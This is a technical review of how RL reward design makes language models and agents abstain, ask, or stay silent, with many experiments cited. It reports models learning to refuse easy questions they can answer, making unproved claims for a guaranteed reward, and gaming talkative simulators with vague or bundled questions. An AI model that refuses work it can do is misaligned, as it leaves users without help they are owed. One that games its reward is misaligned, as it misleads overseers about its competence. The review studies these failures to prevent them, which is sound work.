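Groups with no correct answers explain why a model learns to abstain on hard questions, but not why it would also abstain on easy ones. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a mechanism for abstention on easy questions.

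They treat the choice to answer as a gate that opens with probability *P*. The reward pushes *P* down if answering loses points on average. Developers usually add a penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, that pulls the trained model back towards the original one. They expect this *KL anchor* to stop a model that is drifting towards abstaining on everything. Che and colleagues show that the same factor multiplies the push from the reward and the pull from the anchor. For a single question,

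change in the gate = *P*(1 − *P*) × [expected gain from answering − β × distance of the gate from its starting point]

where β is the strength of the anchor. The factor *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As answers become rare, the model gets less reward signal from them, and the anchor also stops pulling it back.

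The analysis predicts a collapse only under three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which happens when the average success rate is below Chow's threshold.
- The model makes its choice on all questions through one shared, limited signal, so the pressure to abstain on hard questions also affects easy ones. A model with a separate setting for each question would learn to follow Chow's threshold.
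- The model can choose to abstain during training.

The average reward rises during the collapse. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and receives 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for abstaining. It earns −0.2 on average if it attempts everything, 0 if it attempts nothing, and 0.2 if it attempts only the easier half, which is the best policy. A training curve that climbs from −0.2 to 0 looks like progress, even though the agent has learned to attempt nothing. In the paper's analysis, the gap between the average reward and 0 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time.

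Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, using a mix of trivia questions, some of which it answered well and others badly. They forced the first word of each output to be a choice between answering and refusing, so that they could read *P* directly. On 500 held-out questions of the kind the model answered well, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

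A control run kept the hard questions in training but removed their effect through the reward. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%, so the pressure to abstain on them had come from the hard ones. These runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so omitting it is not enough to prevent the collapse.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B shows that the collapse can be temporary. When training began, this model already refused about half the questions it could answer. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering. It stayed that way for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Few projects would continue a run for that long after the model had almost stopped answering, so the collapse would usually look permanent.

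The experiments test a deliberately simple case. Che and colleagues built the training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and the model had to decide at its first word whether to refuse. But an agent can ask a question at any step, including after searching and reading, and may choose its questions less uniformly.

However, independent evidence supports the idea that pressure spreads between tasks. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to judge whether programs were correct or buggy and measured how updates on one kind of program affected verdicts on the other. An update on correct programs moved the verdicts on buggy ones 0.89 to 0.99 times as far as an update on other buggy programs did. When they trained one model only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs it judged correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 steps. Similarly, an agent trained only on tasks where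 it should ask for help could learn to ask on every task.

GRPO's division causes a further problem once answers are rare. If only one of eight rollouts answers, its advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for mistakes. Che and colleagues show that this effectively sets the penalty to 1, which moves the threshold for answering to 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but training now also encourages answers at 60% or 70%, so a reward that first made the model too cautious can then make it careless on some questions.

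### When acting survives

*Honesty Is a Race* studies whether a model will keep attempting something difficult when an easier option always earns a reward. To a first approximation, it will if *pr* is greater than *b*, where *p* is its success rate before training, *r* is the reward for success and *b* is the guaranteed reward for the easier option. For example, if an agent gets 1 for success, 0 for failure and always 0.3 for asking for help, its success rate before training must be above 30% for it to keep acting.

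In one test, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a penalty that varied between runs. Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered. Each run lasted 100 steps:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Success rate needed | Runs | Share of test problems on which the model abstained |
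|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If it had applied Chow's threshold to each problem separately, it would have answered those.

The run with a penalty of 2.93 should also have collapsed, since a 70% success rate is below the 75% it needed. It didn't, because within 40 steps the model's success rate on the training problems it answered rose above 75%. This is the race in the paper's title, in which the model keeps attempting problems if it becomes accurate enough before its attempts become too rare to learn from.

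Bottman and Oblomkov used a logic task to test whether improvement makes the difference. The model could claim that a conclusion followed from some facts, which earned a fixed reward without proof, or try to show that it did not follow. In the main runs, the second option was rewarded only when a checker accepted the model's work. In the control runs, it was rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improving brought no extra reward. Nine pairs of runs were compared, all starting below the threshold. In five pairs, the model with the checker was still making honest attempts at the end, and in two more the outcome was unclear. In all nine control runs, the model ended up making unproved claims instead. The safe option in this task was a false claim rather than a refusal, but it was rewarded in the same way.

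An experiment with search agents shows how much the starting skill matters. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that required several searches of Wikipedia. Correct answers earned 1, wrong answers earned 0, and refusals earned a fixed amount:

| Starting point | Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior search training | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
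| No prior search training | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Trained on example searches | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| Trained on example searches | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Trained on example searches | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% |

A reward of 0.05 for refusing was enough to ruin an agent that could otherwise have learned to answer about half the questions. Agents that had first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model did not collapse, even when refusing earned 0.80. These results are especially relevant to asking for help because the agents used tools over several steps, and a designer would think a small bonus for asking was just as harmless.

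Agents can come to answer fewer questions even when refusing earns no reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained search agents with a reward for how closely the answer's words matched the reference. A missing answer earned 0, the same as a completely wrong one. In runs that collapsed, the agents answered fewer and fewer questions, while the accuracy of the answers they did give stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues think the agents were avoiding the effort of complex reasoning. But even a poor answer could have earned partial credit, so the reward doesn't fully explain the decline. General instability in training may have contributed.

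### Why ternary rewards sometimes work

Several studies have rewarded correct answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1 without the models abstaining on every question. The best-known method, TruthRL, trains models with this reward and GRPO. When Gao and colleagues reproduced it on Natural Questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, and its correct answers only from 38.7% to 34.9%. In the nine runs by Zhang, Wang and colleagues with an abstention reward of 0, the models still answered between 20% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset.

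Che and colleagues reconcile their theory with the reported successes of TruthRL and *TIAR* in three ways. Both methods use a penalty of 1, so the distortion that replaces larger penalties with 1 doesn't affect them. Their training data may also have been easy enough that answering every question gained points on average. A rising average reward also doesn't rule out a collapse, because the theory predicts that the reward will rise during a collapse.

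The argument about the training data is plausible but cannot explain every case. Llama answered only 38.7% of Natural Questions correctly before training, so answering everything would have lost points, yet it still answered nearly half after training. The point about average reward matters less when a study also reports how often the model answers, as these reproductions do. It seems that the theory shows when a collapse is possible, and that details such as batch size and how quickly the model improves affect whether it happens.

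### Signs to watch during training

Needless caution is easiest to see on tasks the agent could already do. Before training, a designer can run the agent several times on a set of should-act tasks and keep those it solves every time. If the agent later asks or abstains on these tasks, neither missing information nor lack of ability is a good explanation. The designer can check whether the agent still has the skill by forcing it to act on the same tasks, as Che and colleagues did.

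The contents of each rollout group give an earlier warning. If a growing share of groups contain only failures and escapes, training is mostly teaching the agent to escape. Later, the rollouts in a group may all do the same thing. If they all abstain, the advantages are zero and training on that group changes nothing. If they all ask and then continue, their rewards may still differ, but the group contains no example of succeeding without asking. Counting zero-advantage groups is not enough to detect the problem, because groups in which every rollout succeeds without asking also have zero advantages and are harmless.

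It also helps to plot the average reward next to the share of tasks the agent attempts and its success rate on those attempts. In a collapse, the reward can rise and the success rate hold steady while the number of attempts falls.

### Making safe credit depend on difficulty

Some fixes reward the model for abstaining only when a question seems too hard for it. In KARL, the reward for abstaining is 1 if every answer in the group is wrong, and −1, the same as for a wrong answer, if at least one is right.

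This alone would not remove the trap. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the rewards are now −1 and 1, and the advantage of abstaining is still 1.73. KARL therefore adds a first stage of training in which half the data uses a simpler reward, with 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. Wrong answers and abstentions then earn the same, so groups that contain nothing else have no effect. The second stage uses the difficulty-based reward throughout. These are the results for Llama on Natural Questions:

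| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL without the simpler reward | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| KARL with the simpler reward on half the data at first | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL with only the simpler reward at first | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

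Without the simpler reward, KARL did little better than the ternary reward, so most of the improvement came from the order of training. The last row shows the opposite danger. After a first stage with only the simpler reward, the model never abstained, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Similarly, if an agent had stopped asking for help, later training would have no questions to reinforce.

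TIAR bases the reward for abstaining on how often the other attempts succeeded. Changing that reward directly also changes the group's average and standard deviation, which weakens the reinforcement of correct answers on hard questions. When this direct approach was tested, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ternary reward. TIAR avoids this by adding its adjustment to the advantage after normalisation. But if every attempt in a group fails, the adjustment is +1, so the advantage of abstaining in the earlier example rises from 1.73 to 2.73. This strengthens the push towards abstaining in the same groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. The reported gains are modest. TIAR had a better abstention score than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with one training run per result.

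AWA-RL, the method in *To Answer or to Abstain*, estimates the agent's success rate *p* on each question before training and sets the basic reward for refusing to 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor chosen by the designer. With γ at 0.2, refusing earns about 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. The method then lowers the reward if a batch contains more refusals than expected, which counteracts the problem when the agent starts to refuse nearly everything. With γ at 0.2, the agent without prior search training refused 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly, whereas a fixed reward of 0.05 had made it refuse almost all of them.

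These methods all treat failure as a reason to abstain, but failure alone is a poor reason to ask a question. A designer who adapts these rewards to questions needs to withhold the credit for choosing the safe option on tasks that the agent fails even with the missing facts.

### Changing the order of training or charging for giving up

The experiments with search agents and KARL suggest teaching the agent to do the task before rewarding it for any safe alternative. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on their logic task, starting with a generous reward for honest attempts and cutting it later. Across three runs, one model trained this way still made honest attempts on at least 67% of the test cases at every check. When they trained the same original model with the lower reward from the start, the figure fell to between 4% and 15% before ending between 20% and 47%.

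They suggest making the cut once the success rate has improved enough that *pr* > *b*. For asking, that would mean training the agent on should-act tasks first and adding any bonus for questions only when its success rate is comfortably higher than the bonus. The first stage would still need some should-ask tasks so that the agent does not stop asking questions.

The reward for acting can also be too high. In the experiments with programs, models given the highest reward for finding bugs found more of them but called about half of the correct programs buggy. Raising the reward for completing should-act tasks could likewise make an agent guess on should-ask tasks.

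Xu and colleagues used a simpler fix for their search agents. They subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never gave an answer. Average accuracy for the 7B model rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, slightly above the 42.2% from a reward for exact matches. Similarly, penalising a booking agent for ending without a booking would discourage it from asking questions to avoid the task. Unlike a penalty for each question, this would not reduce the reward for an agent that asks a useful question and then makes the booking. It would not discourage an agent from asking a needless question before finishing the job, and it would have to exempt impossible tasks.

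### Reporting confidence and deciding later

The repair that Che and colleagues propose takes abstaining out of training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence *c*, a number from 0 to 1. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where α sets the importance of being correct. Only in use does a threshold decide which answers to show. The model practises answering throughout training, so it cannot learn to stop.

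α must be greater than 1. If α is 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1. The reward would then encourage models to fail reliably. With α at 2, the value used in the experiments, the first model earns 1.39 on average and the second still earns 1.

In three runs with the 1.5B model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A single run with the 7B model reached 94% accuracy and showed 98% of its answers. A small added component derived the confidence from the model's internal activity. It remains untested whether a model that states its confidence in words would learn as well.

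Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar separation on three models and three datasets. They trained each model only to answer correctly, then fitted a separate estimator of whether each answer was right. To compare this fairly with TruthRL, they adjusted the threshold for answering so that both methods answered the same share of questions. Their method had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage came from one model, and on the other two their method's average error rate was slightly higher. The designer can also change the threshold at any time without retraining, which is a clearer benefit.

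An equivalent method for an agent that asks questions would have it attempt every should-act task during training, in a sandbox where mistakes do no harm, and use a threshold to decide when it asks in real use. The agent would still need separate practice on should-ask tasks to learn which questions to ask. The system would also need to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed after hearing the user's answer, because the break-even comparison requires both that estimate and confidence in the result.

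## Not asking because questions are penalised

Penalising each question is the simplest way to discourage needless asking, but it can also suppress useful questions. This can happen for two reasons, which need different fixes. The penalty may be larger than the benefit of an answer, so the agent earns more reward by not asking. Or asking may still be worthwhile, but the agent asks too rarely during training to learn this.

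### When silence earns the most reward

Suppose a question raises the agent's chance of success from 60% to 90%, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the penalty for asking is 0.2, asking raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.7. If the penalty is 0.35, asking lowers the expected reward to 0.55, and a well-trained agent will stop asking. Further training won't bring the questions back, because this reward favours not asking.

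Whether this counts as help-avoidance depends on how much the question bothers the user. Most travellers would rather answer one short question than accept a 30-point higher risk of a wrong ticket. For them, a penalty of 0.35 is too high, and the agent has learned to withhold questions they would have welcomed. A designer can set the penalty by estimating how much extra risk of failure users would accept to avoid a question.

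Hidden penalties for asking add to the explicit one. With the discounting described in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, a factor of 0.9 per turn would reduce the expected reward after one question from 0.9 to 0.81. An explicit penalty above 0.21 would then suppress the question, whereas without discounting it would have to exceed 0.3.

### When training runs out of questions

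Suppose the penalty for asking is 0.2, so asking is worthwhile, but the agent asks in only 2% of its rollouts. A group of five rollouts then has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of containing a question. The agent can't learn from the other 90% of groups that asking works better. A group would need 114 rollouts to have a 90% chance of containing a question.

Poor questions early in training can push the ask rate this low. If the agent's first questions raise its success rate only from 60% to 65%, they don't make up for the 0.2 penalty on each one, and training suppresses them. The agent then gets too little practice to learn the better questions that would have raised its success rate to 90%.

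GRPO can also suppress questions that are worth their cost. Take groups of five in which one rollout asks and succeeds 90% of the time, while the other four guess and succeed 60% of the time. In 13% of these groups, all four guesses are right. A successful question that costs 0.2 then earns 0.8 against 1 for the others, and dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2, the lowest possible in a group of five. Averaging over all outcomes gives these results:

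| Question cost | Change in expected reward from asking | Average advantage of the rollout that asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.52 |
| 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

At a penalty of 0.2, training barely encourages the question, and at 0.25 it discourages the question even though it is worth asking according to the break-even calculation. Without the division, the average advantage would have the same sign as the change in expected reward.

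Rewarding good questions does not help an agent that never asks any. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the reward for informative replies provides no signal when a rollout contains no clarification, so the paper adds a separate bonus that depends on whether the request is labelled ambiguous. Staying silent on a clear request does not earn this bonus, so the agent cannot get it by never asking.

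A designer can find out which cause is at work by forcing the agent to ask on a sample of tasks where it should ask, then scoring the results with the training reward. If asking scores higher than not asking, even after the penalty, the agent has too few examples of asking. If it scores lower, either the penalty is too high or the questions are too poor to justify it.

### An analogy from penalising long reasoning

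A penalty can appear to work before it does harm, as shown by an experiment on reasoning length rather than questions. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from their recent activity and can write out its reasoning first. One version of its training penalised longer reasoning, however good the prediction was.

This looked successful only early in training, when the quality score reached 72.8% and the median reasoning length was 6 tokens, compared with 52 for the baseline model. As training continued, the share of outputs with explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly below the baseline's 65.5%.

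Another version penalised only reasoning beyond a fixed length, and only when the prediction passed a quality check. It ended with explicit reasoning in 97.4% of outputs and a quality score of 74.0%. Setting the allowed length separately for each input raised the quality score to 75.2% and cut the median reasoning length from 42 tokens to 24.

This is only an analogy, because a model can reason without anyone's help, whereas a question brings in information from the user. A designer would also need to change the quality check before using it for questions. If four rollouts each guess with a 60% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right. Comparing successful rollouts would then make nearly every question look unnecessary, because at least one rollout guessed correctly without asking. A fair comparison would use the average results of asking and of guessing over many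 attempts.

### Do preference ratings penalise questions?

Human preference ratings can implicitly penalise questions if raters judge single replies without seeing how the conversation ends. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues suggest in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that such ratings undervalue clarification. They found that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when a request lacked important information, but they did not test whether ratings were the cause.

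Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offer the same explanation, also as speculation. Their remedy is to postpone the rating until a simulated user has answered the model's question and the model has given its final answer. The method then compares asking the question with answering directly, and prefers whichever gives more users the answer they wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions without a numerical penalty.

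They tested this on factual questions, many of which had several possible meanings. After training on these delayed preferences, a Llama 2 model's ask rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its answer score rose from 21.3 to 24.3 out of 100. But its decisions about when to ask matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices at the same ask rate.

The experiment does not show that ordinary ratings penalise questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi used an existing reward model, trained on ratings of single replies, only to choose between different questions, and it chose less useful ones than their method did. They did not use it to choose between asking and answering, which is where a penalty would appear.

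*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. It examined UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of preference data, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on such data could teach a model to ask less. But the replies with questions may also have been worse in other ways, and the count included every kind of question.

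They also evaluated Llama 7B models trained on three sets of real human feedback. Two common training methods reduced the models' use of "grounding acts" by an average of 7.0% and 12.1%. These include clarifying and follow-up questions, but also acknowledgements such as "I understand", so the averages don't show how much clarification fell. In a separate experiment with synthetic preferences, clarifying questions made up about 0.5% of a Mistral model's replies before preference training and 0.9% after, with wide margins of error. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%.

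People who see a conversation through to the end may value questions more. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 33 people with programming experience worked with one of three coding agents at a time. An agent trained to ask useful questions did so in 98% of sessions, and participants rated the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They often said the other two agents, GPT-5 and the untrained version of the same agent, asked too few. Participants did not also rate single replies, so the study can't show how much seeing the outcome changed their judgement.

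The evidence makes a hidden penalty plausible but does not measure its size. A designer can estimate the penalty in a particular reward model by using it to score useful questions and confident guesses on tasks where the agent should ask, then checking whether the guesses score higher.

### Telling help-avoidance from not noticing the gap

An agent that doesn't ask a question when it should may have learned to avoid questions, or it may not have noticed that anything was missing. To help separate these explanations, the designer can run the same tasks twice, once normally and once with a rule that the agent must ask one question before acting. If the agent asks about the missing fact in the second run and then does much better, it was capable of getting help.

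In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), Berant, Chen and colleagues made an untrained model ask a question before answering queries about financial documents. Asking raised its accuracy on ambiguous queries from 52.3 to 62.7 out of 100, but lowered it on clear ones from 71.5 to 68.9.

The result needs careful interpretation, because an instruction to ask suggests that something is missing. The designer can weaken this hint by letting the agent reply that it has nothing to ask and by including should-act tasks. The simulator's replies can also reveal too much. In the experiments by Zhang, Knox and Choi, a Llama 2 model trained to ask every time scored 38.3 on unambiguous questions, while one trained to answer directly scored 25.4. The simulator had access to the expected answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, the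 remaining replies may still have given useful clues. If forced questions help just as much on should-act tasks, the improvement probably doesn't come from supplying missing information.

The agent's written reasoning provides a second check. In the flight example, it might write, "I don't know when they need to arrive, so I'll take the cheaper flight." The agent has noticed the gap and guessed anyway, as Claude did in some of the *HiL-Bench* failures. Reasoning that never mentions the gap is weaker evidence that the agent missed it, since a model doesn't always write down everything that affects its choice. Training against questions may also discourage the agent from writing the reasoning that used to lead to them.

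The two checks work best together:

| Does the reasoning name the gap? | What happens when the agent must ask? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It asks about the gap and the result improves | Help-avoidance, if the improvement exceeds the cost |
| Yes | The result does not improve | The agent asks badly or can't use the answer |
| No | It asks about the gap and the result improves | Unclear, because the instruction may have revealed the gap |
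| No | It asks about something else | The agent has not noticed the gap |

For the unclear case, the designer can run an earlier version of the model, from before the training, on the same tasks. If that version asks about the gap unprompted, the training probably suppressed the question.

Agents can also ask too few questions when there is no penalty for asking. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues trained one simulated household robot to imitate successful examples, with no penalty for questions. On new tasks that required more questions than its examples had, it asked only 0.8 times as many as it needed to and succeeded 34% of the time.

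### Free questions up to a budget

Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained robots with reinforcement learning, allowing them a set number of questions without penalty. A user might ask for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot had to explore, work out which one the user meant and deliver it. It could ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location.

For each task, the researchers calculated *K*, the smallest number of questions needed to identify the object. Separate robots were allowed *K*, *K* + 1, *K* + 2 or *K* + 4 questions without penalty, and each further question reduced the reward by 0.05. Success earned 10, each completed subgoal earned 2.5, and useful questions earned up to 1 in total, so the extra free questions earned no additional reward.

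Robots with larger budgets succeeded more often but also asked more questions relative to the minimum needed. The paper shows this trade-off in a graph and does not list the success rate for each budget. In the main results, which use the default budget of *K*, robots succeeded 89.8% of the time in unfamiliar homes and asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary.

The robot went so far over its budget because the penalties for asking and for delay were small next to the reward for success. An extra question carried a penalty of 0.05, plus 0.01 for the time step it used. The discount factor of 0.99 per step reduced the value of a later success by up to another 0.1, so delay mattered more than the stated penalty for asking. An extra question was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points.

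The success rate rose when the budget changed, although by the same calculation the change should have had little effect. Small, immediate penalties may affect training more than their size suggests, or some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

In other runs, a robot that could not ask questions succeeded 33.7% of the time, about as often as one that picked a matching object at random (37.3%). A robot rewarded for subgoals but not for useful questions asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary and still succeeded only 34.9% of the time. Removing the penalty would therefore not have been enough, because the robot also had to learn which questions to ask. With a reward only for success and a small penalty per step, the robot asked nothing and never succeeded. Because it failed at the whole task, this run is not evidence that it avoided asking for help in particular.

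A free question budget removes the penalty that would otherwise suppress early, clumsy questions, but someone has to choose the right number of free questions. Every task in this study needed at least one question, so the results don't show what happens on tasks where the agent should act without asking. On those tasks, a free question gives the agent no reason to stay silent.

### Giving the agent the cost as an input

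A fixed cost or budget treats every user alike, although a driver using a voice assistant and an analyst at a desk may tolerate very different numbers of questions. Berant and colleagues trained a single model to adjust by including the cost in its prompt. The reward for a conversation was

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × words in the answer,

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. In each training conversation, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The model could answer directly, give answers for several meanings, or ask one question first. If a question improves expected accuracy by more than α points, asking beats answering directly.

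To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the researchers sampled many conversations for each query and pair of penalties, covering the different things a user might mean. They found which sequence of actions scored best on average, so a direct answer that happened to match one user's meaning was not chosen if it failed the others. They then trained Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, on the best conversations that followed the chosen sequence, and repeated this process three times.

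On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that are often ambiguous, the trained model asked less as the cost rose. Two stronger models that only read the costs in their prompts did not respond as reliably:

| Model | Ask rate at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

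Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking increased. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, but cut back less than the trained model did. These results are from late 2025, and newer models may respond better to a stated penalty.

The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties unseen in training, but it was less reliable on individual queries than these averages suggest. On AmbigQA, when the penalty rose from 0 to 20, the model made 45% of the changes it should have made, and 49% of the changes it made were correct. On the financial queries, the figures were 62% and 58%. The penalty therefore controls how often the agent asks much better than which questions it drops.

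Varying the penalty may also keep questions from disappearing during training. A third of the conversations have no penalty for questions, so the model continues to practise asking while it learns not to ask when the penalty is high. Berant and colleagues did not test this benefit separately. They also leave inferring the penalty from a user's behaviour to later work, so someone must still choose it in real use.

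### Late costs and penalties for useless questions

Adding the penalty later gives the agent time to learn to ask well. A penalty of 0.2 discourages a question that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, but not one that raises it by 30. The designer can train without a penalty until questions the agent is forced to ask improve results by well over the planned penalty, then phase the penalty in.

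Two published methods come close to this. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to clarify a research request before the research begins. The agent first learns from expert dialogues, then explores freely in a second stage. Penalties for repeated or off-topic questions apply only in the second stage because, according to the paper, the expert dialogues contain no flaws to penalise. *AgentAsk* (2025), which adds clarification between cooperating agents, also starts with imitation and then uses reinforcement learning, giving the final task result more weight as training progresses. Neither method compares early and late penalties, so the argument for delaying them rests mainly on the break-even calculation. The reasoning experiment suggests that a behaviour can still collapse late in training if the penalty continues.

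There is better evidence for penalising only useless questions. Sun and colleagues rewrote precise coding and research tasks as vague requests, and gave the originals to a simulated user. The agent was not penalised for a question the user could answer from the original. It lost 0.1 for a question the user could not answer, and 0.5 for one that required the user to do extra work, such as inspecting the code. It gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer.

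With training, the agent's ask rate on vague requests rose from 50% to 100% for finding the code that needed changing, and from 51% to 85% for research. It stayed low on precise requests. Questions that the user could not answer became more common at first and then declined, so the agent seems to have started asking more before it learned which questions were useful. A penalty on every question might have stopped this learning early on.

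In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the reward terms for question quality mainly saved the user's time. Without them, the share of coding sessions that demanded little effort from the user fell from 75.6% to 37.8%. Their effect on the task itself was less clear. The score for finding the right code was 56.3 with the full reward and 53.4 without those terms, but 56.8 with training on task success alone.

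This approach works only if the simulator can tell which questions are useless, which is easy when it has the full request and much harder with real users. It also still penalises uncertain questions. If a question has a one in five chance of requiring extra work, asking it lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.1. In the study with real people, some participants still complained of excessive or generic questions.

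For most projects, penalising only useless questions is the best starting point, because it discourages needless questions on tasks where the agent should act without asking, but doesn't penalise good ones. Allowing a set number of questions without penalty is a reasonable substitute when the designer knows how many facts each task lacks but can't judge individual questions. Once the agent asks well, the designer can add a penalty for every question to reflect the time that even good ones take.

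None of these changes will quickly get an agent that has already stopped asking questions to start again. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by supplying the question. Its method trains on pairs of replies, and where the original dialogue contains a clarifying question, that question starts as the preferred reply. If the model guesses instead, its guess becomes the rejected reply. Even a model that never asks therefore gets a useful training signal from every example where it should have asked. When the model does ask, a simulated user responds, and the model's question replaces the original as the preferred reply only if the conversation ends with the right answer. The method needs dialogues in which a person or a classifier has labelled where a question belongs, so mistakes in those labels could teach the agent to ask in the wrong places.

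## Vague and bundled questions that earn credit

An agent can ask often without looking for the fact it lacks. Suppose the booking agent gives no thought to arrival times and asks, "Is there anything else I should know?" A talkative simulator that has the user's full goal may reply, "Yes, I have to be in Chicago by noon." The agent books the right flight and earns the reward without working out that the deadline mattered. Many real users would think their request was complete and answer, "No, that's all", which would leave the agent guessing.

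A generic open question like this one is the simplest way to earn credit without seeking the missing fact. An agent can also ask many questions in one turn, so that at least one is likely to earn credit, or ask the simulator for the solution. These tactics work because the reward depends on what the simulator reveals, so the simulator's rules matter as much as the reward.

### How a talkative simulator teaches vagueness

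*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes preliminary experiments in which an agent learned to repeat vague questions. The simulated customer came from τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and its prompt asked for natural conversation, no invented facts, and information revealed "gradually instead of all at once". A simulated customer with two more details to mention then needs a cue to mention the next one, and a vague invitation to say more works well as that cue. The instruction to reveal information gradually was meant to make the conversation realistic, but it also made vague questions a dependable way to extract the customer's goal.

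The reward did little to discourage vague or bundled questions. It measures how much a question and its reply raise the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers using a gift card. Asking how they want to pay earned 0.65, meaning each token of the goal (a word or part of a word) became about 1.9 times as likely on average. Asking them to confirm the exchange earned −0.05 because the reply added nothing. The reward filters out useless confirmations, but a vague question that gets the gift card number can earn as much as a precise one.

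The stricter simulator answers broad questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the agent to be more specific. It gives details only in response to a specific, relevant question. The paper used it to train a small model that asks questions on the agent's behalf, then tested that model with the talkative simulator. The model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training, even though vague questions would have worked again. This is good evidence that the model had not learned to rely on vague questions.

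The effect on task success is harder to judge. The agent succeeded on 17.8% of tasks with the trained model's questions, 14.9% with the untrained model's and 15.4% with none. But an agent that received the user's full goal at the start succeeded only 18% of the time, so better questions could have raised the success rate only slightly. The paper gives no figures for the failed runs with the talkative simulator, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the stricter simulator.

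### What InfoPO rewards

The reward in *InfoPO* does not need the user's true goal. It scores each turn by how much the reply changes the probability of the agent's next action. The method takes the action that the agent went on to perform and calculates its probability twice, once with the reply in the context and once with "No information found" in its place:

turn reward = average over the action's tokens of (log probability with the reply − log probability without it).

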